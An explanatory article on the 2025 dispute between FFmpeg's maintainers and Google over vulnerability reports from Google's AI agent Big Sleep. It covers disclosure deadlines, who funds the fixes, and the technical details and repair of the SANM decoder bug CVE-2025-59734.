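# The FFmpeg dispute with Google over AI-found bugs and disclosure deadlines

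## FFmpeg, Google's bug-hunting and the 90-day deadline before August 2025

FFmpeg is free, open-source software for reading, converting and playing audio and video. A great many people use it daily, most of them through browsers, media players and streaming services that build on its libraries. In late 2025 its developers had a public dispute with Google over security bugs that Google's AI system Big Sleep had begun to find in FFmpeg. Google reported the bugs under a deadline after which it would publish the details. The developers objected that the reports came without money or patches (code changes that fix a bug). Google's defenders replied that the bugs were real and that reporting and publishing them made users safer.

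Google engineers had been fixing bugs in FFmpeg since 2009 and searching for them since about the end of 2011. Its 90-day disclosure deadline was also years older than Big Sleep. Part of the later dispute was about what Google had given the project over those years.

### Who makes FFmpeg and who pays

FFmpeg (2025) listed some of its users when it applied to Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund, a public programme that pays for the upkeep of open-source software. The list includes VLC, Firefox, Chromium (the open-source base of Google's Chrome browser), YouTube, Vimeo, Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services, and the Perseverance rover on Mars. More than 500,000 files on GitHub match the name of one FFmpeg library, libavcodec. GStreamer, the nearest independent rival, gets most of its format support from FFmpeg.

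Contributors govern the project. Under the rules on FFmpeg's *Community* page, anyone who has written more than 20 patches in the past 36 months belongs to a General Assembly, which elects one five-person committee for technical disputes and another for personal ones. Thousands of people have contributed over two decades, including hobbyists, researchers, employees of large companies and some developers on outside contracts. It is therefore fair to call the project "volunteer-run", although some contributors are paid for their work.

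Far fewer people fix security bugs. Michael Niedermayer, who works in Austria and has contributed since 2001, said in the same application that he does most of the security fixes. He is a maintainer, a person who reviews changes to an open-source project, fixes its bugs and publishes its releases, often unpaid. Third parties regularly support his FFmpeg work, and he co-founded the company FFlabs.

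FFmpeg's funding is small for software so widely used. Software in the Public Interest's *Treasurer's report 2025-06-01* (2025), draft accounts from the nonprofit that holds FFmpeg's money, shows about $204,779 in hand on 1 July 2025. Over the previous six months, donors had given $46,522, including only $1,403 in June, and the project had spent $27,264 on software development. The Sovereign Tech Agency's *FFmpeg* page lists a public investment of €157,580 for 2024 and 2025. *Germany's Sovereign Tech Fund Now Supporting FFmpeg* (Larabel, 2024) quotes an announcement in which FFmpeg called the fund its first governmental sponsor.

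The 2025 application requested €65,000 for Niedermayer to triage incoming bug reports and fix the bugs, the work at issue in the dispute. (Triage means checking whether a report is real, how serious it is and who should deal with it.) The work would take about 460 hours over nine months. The stated reason for the request was that a growing number of automated systems, including AI, were testing FFmpeg. Software in the Public Interest's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) confirms that the fund sponsored FFmpeg again and that six projects went ahead, the same number as in the application.

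### Why the decoders keep breaking

A decoder is code that turns audio or video compressed in a particular format back into sound or pictures. FFmpeg's developers write most of their decoders in C, a fast language in which the programmer is responsible for checking that each read or write stays inside the right piece of memory. Media files contain many numbers that describe their layout, such as lengths, counts and positions in tables. A decoder has to act on these numbers, which are chosen by whoever makes the file.

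*Patching ffmpeg into shape* (2009) describes a bug in FFmpeg's decoder for the Vorbis audio format. The decoder read an eight-bit number, which can be as high as 255, from the file and used it as a position in a table. If the table was too short and the code didn't check the number, the program could read memory past the table's end. Other mistakes let a file make the program write outside the table, or read or write memory it has already released, which is called a use-after-free. Some of these errors only crash the program, but others let an attacker run code on the victim's machine. A bug that an attacker can use to do harm is called a vulnerability.

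Two Google security engineers, Jurczyk and Coldwind (2014), called FFmpeg's code "a paradise for any bug hunter" in *FFmpeg and a thousand fixes*. They cited its roughly 832,000 lines, much of which parsed complex and often proprietary formats, and its many contributors, whose awareness of security varied. Old formats add to the exposure even if hardly anyone uses them, because an attacker can send a victim a file in any format that the victim's copy of FFmpeg will open. Jurczyk and Coldwind therefore advised users to leave out decoders they did not need.

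### What Google gave FFmpeg before 2025

In the earliest episode, Google paid for repairs. In 2009 Will Dormann of CERT, a centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, found a batch of FFmpeg bugs by fuzzing, which means feeding a program huge numbers of automatically altered inputs until it fails. *Patching ffmpeg into shape* describes how its author, who had just joined the Chrome team, fixed them as part of that job.

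A much larger campaign followed after Jurczyk and Coldwind read about a flaw in an FFmpeg module of under 400 lines and suspected that the rest of the code held many more. They gathered about 7,000 sample media files, corrupted them by flipping bits, swapping bytes and cutting files short, and fed the results to FFmpeg. The first run lasted about a week and exposed around 130 distinct problems. They guessed that 10% to 20% were easily exploitable, but said nobody had confirmed the figure. Their post on Google's security blog describes growing from about 500 processor cores to 2,000. By January 2014, after more than two years, 1,120 commits (recorded changes to the code) in FFmpeg's history credited the pair with finding the bug.

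The longer post lists the sixteen people who wrote those 1,120 commits, and Google's Jurczyk and Coldwind are not among them. Niedermayer wrote 750, roughly one a day for 23 months. Most of the rest came from developers of Libav, a project that had split off from FFmpeg and still shared much of its code. Ronald Bultje wrote 108, Luca Barbato 91 and Martin Storsjö 77. In *Security & Fuzzing*, the Libav developer lu_zero (2014) described the same arrangement, thanking Jurczyk and Coldwind for the altered files while his own project fixed the bugs.

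Bultje may have written some of his 108 fixes while working for Google. Early in 2011 he had announced on his blog, in *Time for something new*, that he was starting as an engineer at "the big G", and he went on to help create Google's VP9 video format. Even so, two thirds of the fixes were Niedermayer's, and Google's engineers thanked him at length without mentioning payment.

In December 2016 Google launched OSS-Fuzz, a free service that continuously fuzzes open-source projects and often catches a bug within hours of the change that caused it. Chang, Arya and colleagues (2017), in *OSS-Fuzz*, reported that in five months it had found over 1,000 bugs in 47 projects, including 17 vulnerabilities in FFmpeg. They acknowledged that integrating with the service and fixing the bugs it found was often a significant amount of work for people coding in their spare time. In response, Google offered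 projects $1,000 for connecting to OSS-Fuzz and up to $20,000 for doing so thoroughly. The reward depended on the quality of the test setup, not on the number of bugs fixed. Google named no recipients, so the offer does not show whether FFmpeg received any money. By 2025 Niedermayer counted 2,710 of his own commits as related to OSS-Fuzz.

Google also paid students to work on FFmpeg through its Summer of Code programme. FFmpeg joined in 2006 and took in three students as late as 2025. In *FFhistory*, a former FFmpeg developer who signs as Kostya puts the early stipend at $4,500, paid to the student for completing a project. One student wrote most of the working decoder for H.265, a major video format, and another introduced multi-threaded decoding, but others took the money and disappeared. The programme paid for new features rather than security maintenance.

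Google also contributed code through Chrome. Chromium's *//media/ffmpeg* instructions strongly encourage developers to send their changes back to FFmpeg, "to minimize the maintenance burden of our local fork". Sending changes back benefits both Google and FFmpeg. Direct donations are harder to trace, because the nonprofit's accounts list totals by category, not by donor.

Google's contributions to FFmpeg before 2025 were valuable, but they went mostly into finding bugs and adding features. There is little evidence that Google regularly paid the person who fixed most of the bugs it found.

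### How Big Sleep finds and confirms a bug

Fuzzing alters files more or less blindly, whereas Big Sleep works from the source code. Google DeepMind built Big Sleep with Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown vulnerabilities in widely used software. Google Project Zero (2024) published a detailed example of Big Sleep's work on SQLite, a popular database engine.

The engineers began with a recent change to SQLite. They gave the AI agent the description and text of the change and told it to look for related problems still in the code. A past fix is a good starting point because programmers tend to repeat a mistake elsewhere. The agent could browse the source and run the program in a debugger on inputs it wrote. Its first test failed because the test needed an extension missing from that build. The agent switched to a feature the build included and eventually produced a one-line database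 query that crashed the program.

SQLite gives ordinary columns non-negative numbers and uses −1 for a row's built-in identifier. The bug occurred because one function turned the column number into an array position without allowing for −1. The engineers' test build contained a check that stopped the program at that point, but in a normal build the function would have written to memory before the start of the array. The agent then wrote an explanation of the cause that the team judged almost ready to send. SQLite's developers fixed the bug the day they heard of it, before it reached an official release.

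The crash is important evidence because a language model can write a convincing account of a bug that does not exist, and a maintainer can check the report by running the input that causes the crash. Google's team also ran a conventional fuzzer for 150 processor-hours without finding the same bug, although they thought a fuzzer tailored to the target would do at least as well as the AI. By the summer of 2025 they had stronger results. Google's *A summer of security* credits Big Sleep, using a lead from Google's threat-intelligence staff, with finding another SQLite flaw, this one known only to attackers.

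In August 2025 Google spokesperson Kimberly Samra, quoted by Dataconomy, said that a human expert checks each report before it is sent, but that the AI agent finds and reproduces each vulnerability without human help. Digital Watch's *Big Sleep AI agent flags vulnerabilities in open‑source projects* gives the same account of Google's first 20 announced finds, some of which were in FFmpeg. Human review should reduce false reports, but it does not produce patches or limit the number of reports. That number was already a concern on 6 August, when Niedermayer (2025) told colleagues in *fuzzer and security issues* that a surge of reports was affecting the release schedule.

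### The 90-day deadline

Someone who finds a vulnerability in another party's software can publish it at once, which helps attackers, or wait for a fix, which may never come. Google Project Zero (2019), in a policy FAQ last updated on 29 July 2025, says that its researchers spent over a decade reporting bugs privately and waiting for fixes before they adopted deadlines. Many fixes took more than six months, and some never arrived. Meanwhile, attackers were regularly finding the same bugs, even though the reports were private.

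The resulting rule, which Project Zero has used since 2021, goes by the name 90+30:

1. On day 0 Project Zero sends the vendor or open-source project a detailed technical description and keeps its own copy private.
2. If a fix reaches users within 90 days, Project Zero publishes the details 30 days after the fix, to give people time to install it. A fix on day 20 means publication on day 50; a fix on day 85 means day 115.
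3. If the developers commit to a fix within 14 days after the deadline, Project Zero may grant that extension. It then publishes by day 120 at the latest.
4. If there is no fix and no such commitment, it publishes on day 90.

This timetable has two exceptions. The deadline is seven days for a vulnerability that attackers are already using. If the developers decline to fix a bug, for example because they consider it too minor, Project Zero makes its report public immediately and adds its assessment of their reasons.

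By July 2025, Project Zero had reported 2,131 vulnerabilities under a 90-day deadline. Of these, 95.5% were fixed in time, and Project Zero published the other 95 before users had a patch. It argues that publishing them does little harm because one bug is usually only part of a working attack, an attacker able to build the other parts could probably find a substitute, and a patch tends to follow soon after a missed deadline.

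That argument depends on there being few unfixed bugs and on fixes arriving soon. Both were true at the pace of human researchers. The 1,927 reports between February 2015 and July 2025 average fewer than 200 a year across every company and project that Project Zero examined. The figures also combine firms that have paid security teams with projects run by volunteers. They cannot show how the deadline works when an AI system sends many reports to a project where one person does most of the fixing. Project Zero's researchers often reduced the work by suggesting a patch, and the lack of patches became one of FFmpeg's complaints.

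### Reporting Transparency

On 29 July 2025 Tim Willis, who leads Google's Project Zero, announced a trial called Reporting Transparency, which also covers Big Sleep's reports. Within about a week of sending a report, Google now publishes the name of the vendor or project, the affected product, the date of the report and the date the deadline expires. It withholds technical details, code that demonstrates the bug and anything else it believes would materially help someone find it. The 90+30 timetable still governs the release of full details, contrary to some press reports that they appear after a week.

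Willis's reason was what he called the "upstream patch gap". An upstream project writes code that other products include. When it fixes a bug, users of those products stay exposed until the makers, who are downstream, ship the fix. An early notice lets those makers watch for the fix and lets outsiders measure how long it takes to reach users. The Record's *Google Project Zero to publicly announce bugs within a week* listed the first six notices: two for Microsoft's Windows, one for a Dolby decoder and three for what appeared to be an internal Google product.

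Willis conceded that the notices might bring "unwelcome noise and attention" to vendors whose code no other vendor uses, since only they could act on the bug. He considered this acceptable because such vendors now accounted for a minority of Project Zero's reports. FFmpeg is close to the ideal case for the policy because browsers and streaming services use its code, but its maintainers get the unwelcome attention too. Until somebody writes a fix, a browser maker that sees the notice has no patch to adopt. It can wait, disable the affected component if it can guess which one, or help with the fix, though the policy does not require it to help.

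Within days, the security writer Bruce Schneier raised two other objections in *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy* (2025). He liked the extra pressure on vendors to patch quickly, but thought that notices with no indication of severity could cause needless panic. He also pointed out that Google is not neutral, because it gains when it publishes flaws that lower confidence in competitors' products.

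Google's texts partly address the second point. Project Zero reports bugs in Google's products through the same procedures that outside researchers use, and it gives Google's teams no head start on bugs in software that Google relies on. One of Schneier's readers noted that half of the bugs then listed were in Google products, which matches The Record's count. In any case, Google is a large user of FFmpeg's code, in Chrome and YouTube, rather than a competitor, so it gains when somebody else repairs that code.

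On panic, Willis had written that the existence of vulnerabilities should by now be "neither surprising nor alarming". That may be true for security staff, but it does not help anyone tell an urgent notice from a trivial one. A notice that names only FFmpeg reads the same whether the bug is in a format that every browser plays or in a decoder for 1990s LucasArts game videos, where the bug that started the dispute was found.

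## The reported bug and its repair, August to October 2025

On 4 August 2025 Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security, announced Big Sleep's first batch of 20 vulnerabilities, in open-source projects including FFmpeg and the image editor ImageMagick. Slashdot's *Google Says Its AI-Based Bug Hunter Found 20 Security Vulnerabilities* quotes a TechCrunch article that described the bugs as not yet fixed. This was partly out of date for FFmpeg, because Michael Niedermayer had written patches for two Big Sleep bugs on 28 and 30 July.

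### The backlog that summer

On 6 August, Niedermayer asked for help from people who could see FFmpeg's private security reports or its OSS-Fuzz results. He asked them to check with him before starting on a bug, to avoid duplicate work. On 8 August, he reported that OSS-Fuzz had 57 open issues in FFmpeg, 17 of them security vulnerabilities. Several of the 17 already had fixes, and one was in libopus, an outside audio library. He said that new issues were arriving faster than before, and that "google big sleep" was now also sending fully AI-generated reports. He said this stream of security issues was one reason version 8.0 was late.

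Both figures count only OSS-Fuzz, and Niedermayer gave no number for Big Sleep. FFmpeg's code history and the CVE numbers, which are public identifiers for known vulnerabilities, give a rough count of at least eight. Seven consecutive numbers, CVE-2025-59728 to CVE-2025-59734, belong to FFmpeg bugs from that summer's Google reports. The code history credits Big Sleep with one more, which Niedermayer fixed on 8 October. The total may be higher because a report that Google withdrew or had not yet published would not appear in either source.

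Only eight AI-found bugs are known from a period of about ten weeks, while 57 issues were open on a single day. Most of the visible backlog therefore came from conventional fuzzing, which Google had been doing to FFmpeg for years. This weakens the idea that AI caused the summer's delay, but it does less to clear Google of responsibility, because Google also runs OSS-Fuzz.

*Commit graph*, a log of changes to the decoder at the centre of the dispute, shows that Niedermayer fixed four OSS-Fuzz issues and two Big Sleep issues in it between 28 July and 21 August. Two of the OSS-Fuzz fixes, from 13 and 17 August, broke the playback of genuine game videos. Another developer, Manuel Lauss, had to loosen one and remove the other that autumn. A rushed security check can easily reject valid files along with malicious ones, particularly in an old format with unusual features, and somebody who knows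 the format then has to work out which files are valid.

### What was wrong with the SANM decoder

The disputed bug is number 440183164 in Google's tracker and CVE-2025-59734 in public databases. It was in the decoder for SANM, also called Smush, the format of LucasArts game videos in the 1990s. Mahol contributed the original 1,271-line decoder in June 2012 (*LucasArts SMUSH video decoder*). Google's earlier fuzzing campaign soon tested it, and in the first five months of 2013 Niedermayer made seven fixes to the decoder that credit Jurczyk and Coldwind (*Commit graph*).

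The faulty part was much newer. Lauss (2025) proposed it in *avcodec/sanm* in March 2025 to support a technique that the game Rebel Assault uses extensively. The game saves a piece of a picture, such as a background or the cockpit, and draws it again later. Lauss's code followed the game's own engine, saving the piece in compressed form and decoding it again each time it was needed.

Google wrote the public description of the flaw, MITRE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025). (MITRE is the nonprofit that runs the CVE programme.) In outline, the error goes like this:

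1. The decoder meets a piece of picture with an invalid size. It gives up on the piece but returns no error, so the surrounding code saves the piece anyway. The decoder still has not settled the dimensions of the video.
2. When the video calls for the saved piece, the decoder shifts the piece's position and tries to decode it again. This time it settles the dimensions and resizes its memory buffers to suit.
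3. One of those buffers holds the saved piece. Resizing can free the old buffer while the decoder is still reading from it.
4. After decoding, the code puts the piece's original position back, and so writes four bytes into memory that the program has already given up.

The bug is a use-after-free with both a read and a write. The read is less serious, since at worst the decoder picks up invalid data. The write may corrupt the data the program uses to track its memory, and such corruption can sometimes help an attacker take over a program. Google described the corruption only as a possibility, and its public description contains no working attack.

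### The repair on 21 August

Niedermayer (2025) posted three patches in *ff-tmp-sanm-unhack* on the evening of 21 August. The first was a cleanup. One check could never fail because earlier code had already made it, so the patch replaced it with an assertion, a line that stops the program if the programmer's assumption is false.

The second patch removed the four-byte write. The old code changed the position inside the saved data, decoded the piece and then changed the position back. Niedermayer instead passed the shift to the decoding routine as two separate numbers, so the code no longer had to change the saved data or restore it.

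The third dealt with the buffer that was lost while the decoder was reading it. Niedermayer made the decoder copy the saved piece into a temporary buffer, work from the copy and free it afterwards, so resizing the original no longer affected the data being read. He thought the problem came from imitating LucasArts' own software, which as far as he knew used its frame buffers "in very strange ways".

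The three patches add 13 lines and remove 17. Their timestamps are 18:40, 18:59 and 19:06 Central European time, so Niedermayer finished the last two within half an hour of the first. That doesn't include the time he spent reading the report, reproducing the crashes and finding the cause. Big Sleep made some of this work easier by supplying the three test files named in the patches with its report.

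Lauss, who had written the routine, then produced a more thorough version of the second patch. His version still passes the shift separately, and also records the size of the saved piece outside the data. It accepts only the two valid lengths for the instruction that recalls a piece, and makes the later LucasArts formats use a simpler method of saving pictures. Niedermayer merged this version along with his own first and third patches at 21:02 UTC, less than four hours after he had opened the request.

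Repairing this one bug took two people an evening's work, and at least one of them understood a 1990s game engine in some detail. That is not much on its own, but both worked for FFmpeg's side. The fixes they merged credit Google's system with finding the bug, not with any of the code that repaired it.

On 9 October Lauss added 34 further changes to the decoder, some to play the old games' videos more faithfully and some to fix flaws that fuzzing had exposed. One change discards saved pieces when a video switches to a different version of the format, because the two versions store them differently.

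### How serious was it?

Google scored the bug 8.7 out of 10, or "High", on CVSS, the usual scale for the severity of vulnerabilities. The score comes from a set of separate judgements called a vector. In this case Google judged that:

- the attacker must be on the same network as the victim or an adjacent one, and the attack is complex to carry out;
- the attacker needs no account or special privileges, and the victim only has to do something ordinary, such as open a file;
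- a successful attack does serious harm to the secrecy and integrity of data, both in the affected program and in other systems;
- the attack has no effect on whether the program or other systems keep running.

Some of these seem inconsistent with the description of the flaw. A media file can arrive from anywhere on the internet, so the limit to nearby networks looks too narrow. Memory corruption often crashes a program, so "no effect" on availability looks too mild. Serious harm to other systems looks too severe for a four-byte write with no demonstrated attack. The 8.7 is best read as Google's estimate of a bad outcome. In June 2026, GCVE's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) still showed the bug as awaiting analysis by the US national vulnerability database, so the score had not yet received an official second opinion.

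There is little evidence that the bug posed an actual danger. On 8 October, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) noted in the CVE record that it knew of no exploitation and that attackers could not readily automate an attack, although it rated the possible technical impact as "total". GCVE also lists a June 2026 statistical estimate of a 0.019% probability of exploitation, lower than for about 94% of scored vulnerabilities.

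As with other old formats, obscurity gave little protection. According to Google, FFmpeg could trigger the bug merely by probing a file, which means examining it to find out whether it is in the SANM format. Commenters in *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*, a discussion on the Hacker News forum, disagreed about which copies of FFmpeg include the decoder. One, plorkyeran, was sure that FFmpeg leaves such old game decoders out by default. Another, IshKebab, ran the command that lists the available formats on Ubuntu, a popular version of Linux, and found SANM in the list, so at least Ubuntu's package includes it.

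### A five-month-old bug

A version of FFmpeg can include the decoder without having the bug. FFmpeg's code history dates the commit with Lauss's routine to 19 March 2025, so the bug was five months old when Big Sleep reported it. Some commentators called the flaw 25 years old, confusing the age of the format with the age of the code.

The CVE record places the flaw's origin earlier, listing the affected versions as 7.1.1 up to, but not including, 8.0, and a starting commit that begins 4d7c609b. Debian's *CVE-2025-59734*, an entry in the Linux distribution's security tracker, names Lauss's commit, b48bd233, instead. The code supports Debian's account, because Lauss's patch of March 2025 created both the routine named in the CVE record's title and the lines that Niedermayer removed in August. Debian also found that the fix went into 8.0 before its release and that none of Debian's own versions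 of FFmpeg contained the flaw. Google may have meant that the flawed code was written after 7.1.1, but the record reads as though 7.1.1 were vulnerable.

If Debian is right, no numbered release of FFmpeg contained the bug, and only people who used the development code between March and August were at risk. That makes the "High" rating much less worrying, but it also reflects well on Big Sleep. Google's system found the bug before it reached a release, and version 8.0 came out without it.

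The wrong version number, a mistake by the party that reported the bug, spread because other databases copy CVE records automatically. OSV's *CVE-2025-59734* (2025) lists FFmpeg versions as far back as 0.8 as affected, although 0.8 predates the SANM decoder. Chainguard, a company that supplies software packages, marked its FFmpeg 7.1 package as awaiting a fix. Chainguard's *CGA-ccc8-vgfx-qf77* states that the repair would not apply cleanly to 7.1 and that FFmpeg's maintainers, who had already fixed the bug, would need to adapt it. The repair more likely fails to apply because 7.1 does not contain the routine it changes.

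Other Big Sleep bugs from the same weeks mattered more to ordinary users but attracted less attention. Debian traced two bugs in the decoder for OpenEXR, an image format, to code that had been in FFmpeg since version 4.4. Niedermayer posted fixes on 6 August, in *out of array fixes in exr*, and copied one of them into the much older 5.1 series about a week later. Debian's *DSA-5985-1*, a security update for its users, covers three of the seven Google CVEs, including these two. Both the early warning and the repair of bugs like these protected people running released software.

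### The timeline against the deadline

The date of the report is slightly uncertain. The CVE record has a public date of 22:00 UTC on 20 August, which is midnight at the start of 21 August in Central Europe. The Hacker News commenter mkl, who looked at Google's tracker, also gave the date as 21 August. Niedermayer's patches followed on that same day, or at most a day later. Taking 21 August as the start gives these dates:

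| Date in 2025 | Event | Days since the report |
|---|---|---|
| 19 March | Lauss's routine enters FFmpeg's code | −155 |
| 21 August | Google reports the bug; Niedermayer merges the fix | 0 |
| 19 September | Google reserves a CVE number | 29 |
| 20 September | 30 days after the fix, when the 90+30 policy would allow publication | 30 |
| 6 October | Google publishes the CVE record | 46 |
| 19 November | The 90-day deadline, had there been no fix | 90 |

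If the report arrived on 20 August, the deadline moves to 18 November, but nothing else important changes. The security company Rapid7 has a CVE entry dated 25 September, but it calls the vulnerability "unspecified". The full public description dates from 6 October. *CVE-2025-59734 FFmpeg* (2025), from the Linux company Red Hat, shows that the company imported the description within the hour and rated the vulnerability's severity as high.

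FFmpeg therefore fixed its best-known Big Sleep bug about three months before the deadline. The fix was in the main code within a day, before Google's one-week limit for giving the first public notice had passed. Google published the CVE record about two weeks later than its policy required. In this case the deadline did not expose an unfixed flaw or force anyone to hurry.

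## The public quarrel of October and November 2025

FFmpeg fixed the SANM bug about ten weeks before it publicly complained about the report. The argument that followed took place mostly in short posts on X, and several news sites then mixed up two of those posts.

### Two posts about one decoder

On 30 October FFmpeg announced a patch for the LucasArts Smush decoder. The patch fixed the first 10 to 20 frames of Rebel Assault II, a 1995 game. FFmpeg added that it aimed to play every video file ever made. On 31 October it posted a link with the words "CVE slop". It also asked whether it was fair for trillion-dollar corporations to run AI over "people's hobby code" and expect volunteers to fix the results.

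It's FOSS's *FFmpeg Calls Google's AI Bug Reports "CVE Slop"* is almost certainly wrong to treat all this as one story, in which Big Sleep found a bug in the opening frames of Rebel Assault II and FFmpeg patched it. TechSpot likewise described a flaw "affecting only early versions" of the game. Niedermayer had merged the security fix on 21 August, and the 30 October post, which It's FOSS reproduces, is about playback and does not mention security. Manuel Lauss had been sending similar playback patches for months. FFmpeg's *May 2025 Archives by date* (2025) lists a set of his for another LucasArts title, "StarWars - Making Magic".

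The bug exposed anyone whose copy of FFmpeg contained it, but the mix-up made it look like a risk only to people who play one thirty-year-old game. In a Hacker News discussion of a later article, the user jsnell accused the FFmpeg account of "gaslighting" readers about the 20 frames. That seems harsh, since FFmpeg's post did not connect the patch with Google's report, but FFmpeg posted about both within a day, which made them easy to confuse.

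The later article came from the technology site The New Stack, under the headline "FFmpeg to Google: Fund us or stop sending bugs". A summary that circulated as *FFmpeg To Google* attributed this choice to FFmpeg itself, but none of the FFmpeg posts that TechSpot, It's FOSS and PiunikaWeb quote contains it. The posts asked for patches. In one quoted by PiunikaWeb, FFmpeg crudely told security researchers to stop congratulating themselves and "just submit a patch". Kieran Kunhya, who ran the account, later gave the full demand in Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for FFmpeg*, saying that Google needed to contribute "either financially or with patches". FFmpeg's question about hobby code suggests that it would have welcomed fewer reports, but that is weaker than telling Google to pay or stop sending them.

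### Who was posting, and who agreed

Kunhya is a codec engineer and longtime FFmpeg contributor. In a comment under *FFpropaganda* (Shishkov, 2025), a contributor who signs as compn wrote that Kunhya "mostly" ran the account's posting. Kostya Shishkov, the former developer who wrote the *FFhistory* posts, replied that Kunhya did not own the account but used it with the approval, silent or otherwise, of other developers. A May 2026 post in Shishkov's *Archive for the ‘CEmpeg’ Category* (2026) refers to someone "formerly responsible" for the account, so someone else may run it now.

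That approval was under review when the quarrel began. On 26 October, after a row between the account and a YouTuber, Niedermayer had asked FFmpeg's developers to vote within seven days on whether to revoke access to the project's social media. The vote was still open when FFmpeg published its first posts about the Smush decoder. One developer voted to keep Kunhya on, arguing that confrontation gets attention on social networks. Compn thought the account should close. Kunhya called the exchanges on X a "rap battle", which is a reason not to read each post as project policy.

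People agreed more about the burden than about the tone. Jean-Baptiste Kempf, the lead developer of the VLC player, said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that the biggest problem was the gap between the resources for finding bugs and those for patching them. Shishkov disliked almost everything about the account, but he also found security people "annoying and rather counter-productive". Niedermayer had complained more mildly in August about the flow of reports.

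TechSpot, It's FOSS and PiunikaWeb published no response from Google. PiunikaWeb quoted Tim Willis of Project Zero, but only from the July announcement of the one-week notices. Others defended Google, including Dan Lorenc of the software supplier Chainguard. According to TechSpot, he argued that publishing information about vulnerabilities serves the public even if it temporarily adds to the maintainers' work.

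TechSpot contrasted his view with that of Mark Atwood, an open-source policy expert who used to work at Amazon. Atwood wrote that he had spent about a week of every year there stopping the company from accidentally harming FFmpeg. He usually began by telling colleagues that FFmpeg was "not a vendor" and that Amazon had no leverage over it because the company had refused to help fund it. Atwood posted this on 16 October, two weeks before the "CVE slop" post, and was writing about Amazon rather than Google. His account is still useful evidence of how a large company can misunderstand a volunteer project.

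Not all security professionals sided with Google. *FFmpeg has a point*, an episode of Boileau and Gray's security podcast, links to a joke by the researcher known as the grugq about "plucky security researcher Google" taking on the "behemoth" FFmpeg.

### Who should pay for the fix

Kunhya's main argument was that a company with Google's resources could write or fund the repairs as well as find the bugs. He accepted that Google spends a great deal on computing power and skilled researchers, and that it regards this as its contribution. He described the wordy reports on niche formats as almost a "denial of service", the term for an attack that swamps a system with requests. That description fits all of Google's automated reports taken together, including those from conventional fuzzing, better than it fits the few known reports from Big Sleep.

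The usual reply was that a bug exists no matter who finds it. NobodyNada, a commenter on Hacker News, pointed out that whoever finds a bug can't be sure nobody else has, especially when a language model can find it. If the bug stays secret, criminals and spying governments can exploit it, perhaps for a decade. This is a good reason for Google to report the bugs it finds, but it doesn't settle who should fix them.

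FFmpeg also asked whether a volunteer working on a 1990s format should have to care about "Google's security issues". The phrase doesn't fit this decoder well. As Dylan16807 argued in *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*, Google gets no value from the Smush format and could have protected itself by switching the decoder off, which would have left everyone else exposed. Some commenters suspected that Google's video-conversion services accept any format, which would give Google a stake, but they offered no evidence. The people who gained most from the report and the repair were probably ordinary users with a full build of FFmpeg, who don't pay for either.

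Some of FFmpeg's supporters went further and said that Google gives nothing back, but Kunhya called Google one of the biggest supporters of open source. He mentioned its student programmes and its code for the video formats VP9 and AV1, in which Google has its own interest. He thought Google's contributions were too small for its use of FFmpeg, which he put at millions of processor cores.

### Does a deadline create a duty?

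Haskellshill asked in *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher* what the threat behind the 90-day deadline was supposed to be. If FFmpeg did nothing, Google would publish a report about code that anyone could already read. Another user, bawolff, thought FFmpeg should be glad that Google waited, since immediate publication was once normal practice. On this view the 90 days are a grace period, maintainers may ignore the report, and users who learn of an unfixed bug can at least disable the decoder.

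Bawolff also said that whoever writes software has a duty to fix its security bugs. Leoedin answered that this would bind everyone who has put a hobby project online, and that any such duty belongs to companies that ship the code to paying customers. Leoedin's position is more plausible, because volunteers have no contract with FFmpeg's users. Most of Google's defenders did not need to claim that volunteers have this duty, since their argument holds even if the maintainers are free to do nothing.

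FFmpeg's volunteers can face pressure to fix a reported bug even though they are free to ignore it. On Hacker News, Orygin argued that a project that cares about its reputation will treat a publication date as a demand. Tpmoney was unconvinced, because FFmpeg's public bug tracker already contained years-old reports of crashes and memory errors. But a CVE has effects that an ordinary bug report does not. In the earlier thread, awakeasleep described how companies' automated scanners pick up a new CVE number and block software that uses FFmpeg, and how frustrated engineers at those companies then press the volunteers. Chainguard's entry for FFmpeg 7.1, probably based on a wrong version number, is a small example of this.

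One proposal was to publish open-source bugs only when a patch is ready. In a project with few people, that could mean never publishing them, and danlitt objected that other users of the library would get no warning in the meantime. Orygin suggested allowing more time or spacing the reports out, which deals better with the difficulty because volunteers would get a workload they could manage and Google would still publish in the end.

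Kunhya said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that Google had gone to the media to advertise its AI before FFmpeg could fix the issues. This complaint does not fit the disputed SANM bug, which Google reported only after its announcement in early August. The complaint is stronger for the first batch of Big Sleep finds.

### The kitten video

After FFmpeg described the decoder as an obscure hobby project, someone on X asked whether using FFmpeg's player to open a Smush video named cutekitten.mp4 could trigger the bug. FFmpeg responded by asking whether it was volunteers' job to fix Google's AI-generated reports. GaryBluto, who copied the exchange into *FFmpeg Dealing with a Security Researcher*, was right that FFmpeg had dodged the question. Opening the file could trigger the bug, because FFmpeg probes a file's contents whatever its name.

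Another commenter, ls612, cited the precedent of the spyware company NSO, which broke into iPhones through Apple's code for JBIG2, an old image format that almost nobody used in messages. Examples involving FFmpeg are harder to find. When brigade asked for a documented attack through its libraries in the past twenty years, dns_snek could offer only a demonstration by the makers of the messaging app Signal. They had shown that a malicious file could take over Cellebrite's phone-searching equipment, which contained a nine-year-old copy of FFmpeg.

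So an attacker can reach an obscure decoder as easily as a popular one, though there is little sign that attackers have tried. Kunhya has a stronger objection to the severity labels. He compared hobby code to a household padlock, which should resist ordinary thieves but does not have to guard Fort Knox. He complained that security researchers mark everything "high", and gave the example, not from Google, of an arithmetic overflow that could turn a pixel the wrong colour and still received a severity of 7.5.

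He also praised Ruikai Peng, a 16-year-old contributor who found a bug three days after it entered the development code and fixed it without requesting a CVE. The SANM bug, by contrast, got a CVE although it probably never reached a numbered release.

Cebert suggested that FFmpeg warn users before it opens a file in a rarely used format. Kvemkon mentioned GStreamer, which sorts its plugins into sets called "base", "good", "bad" and "ugly". Either compromise would help both sides by letting FFmpeg keep its old decoders without exposing every user to them.

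### "Slop" and the demand for patches

People usually use "slop" for AI-written bug reports that are vague, wrong or invented, and Google's report was none of these. Jsnell looked it up and could not see how it could be much better, since it located and explained the error and gave exact steps to reproduce it. The word had misled a maintainer of another open-source project, posting as anon_oss, who was already on FFmpeg's side and had started by telling Google to get lost. After reading jsnell's description, anon_oss apologised and admitted to having assumed the report was "the usual AI slop".

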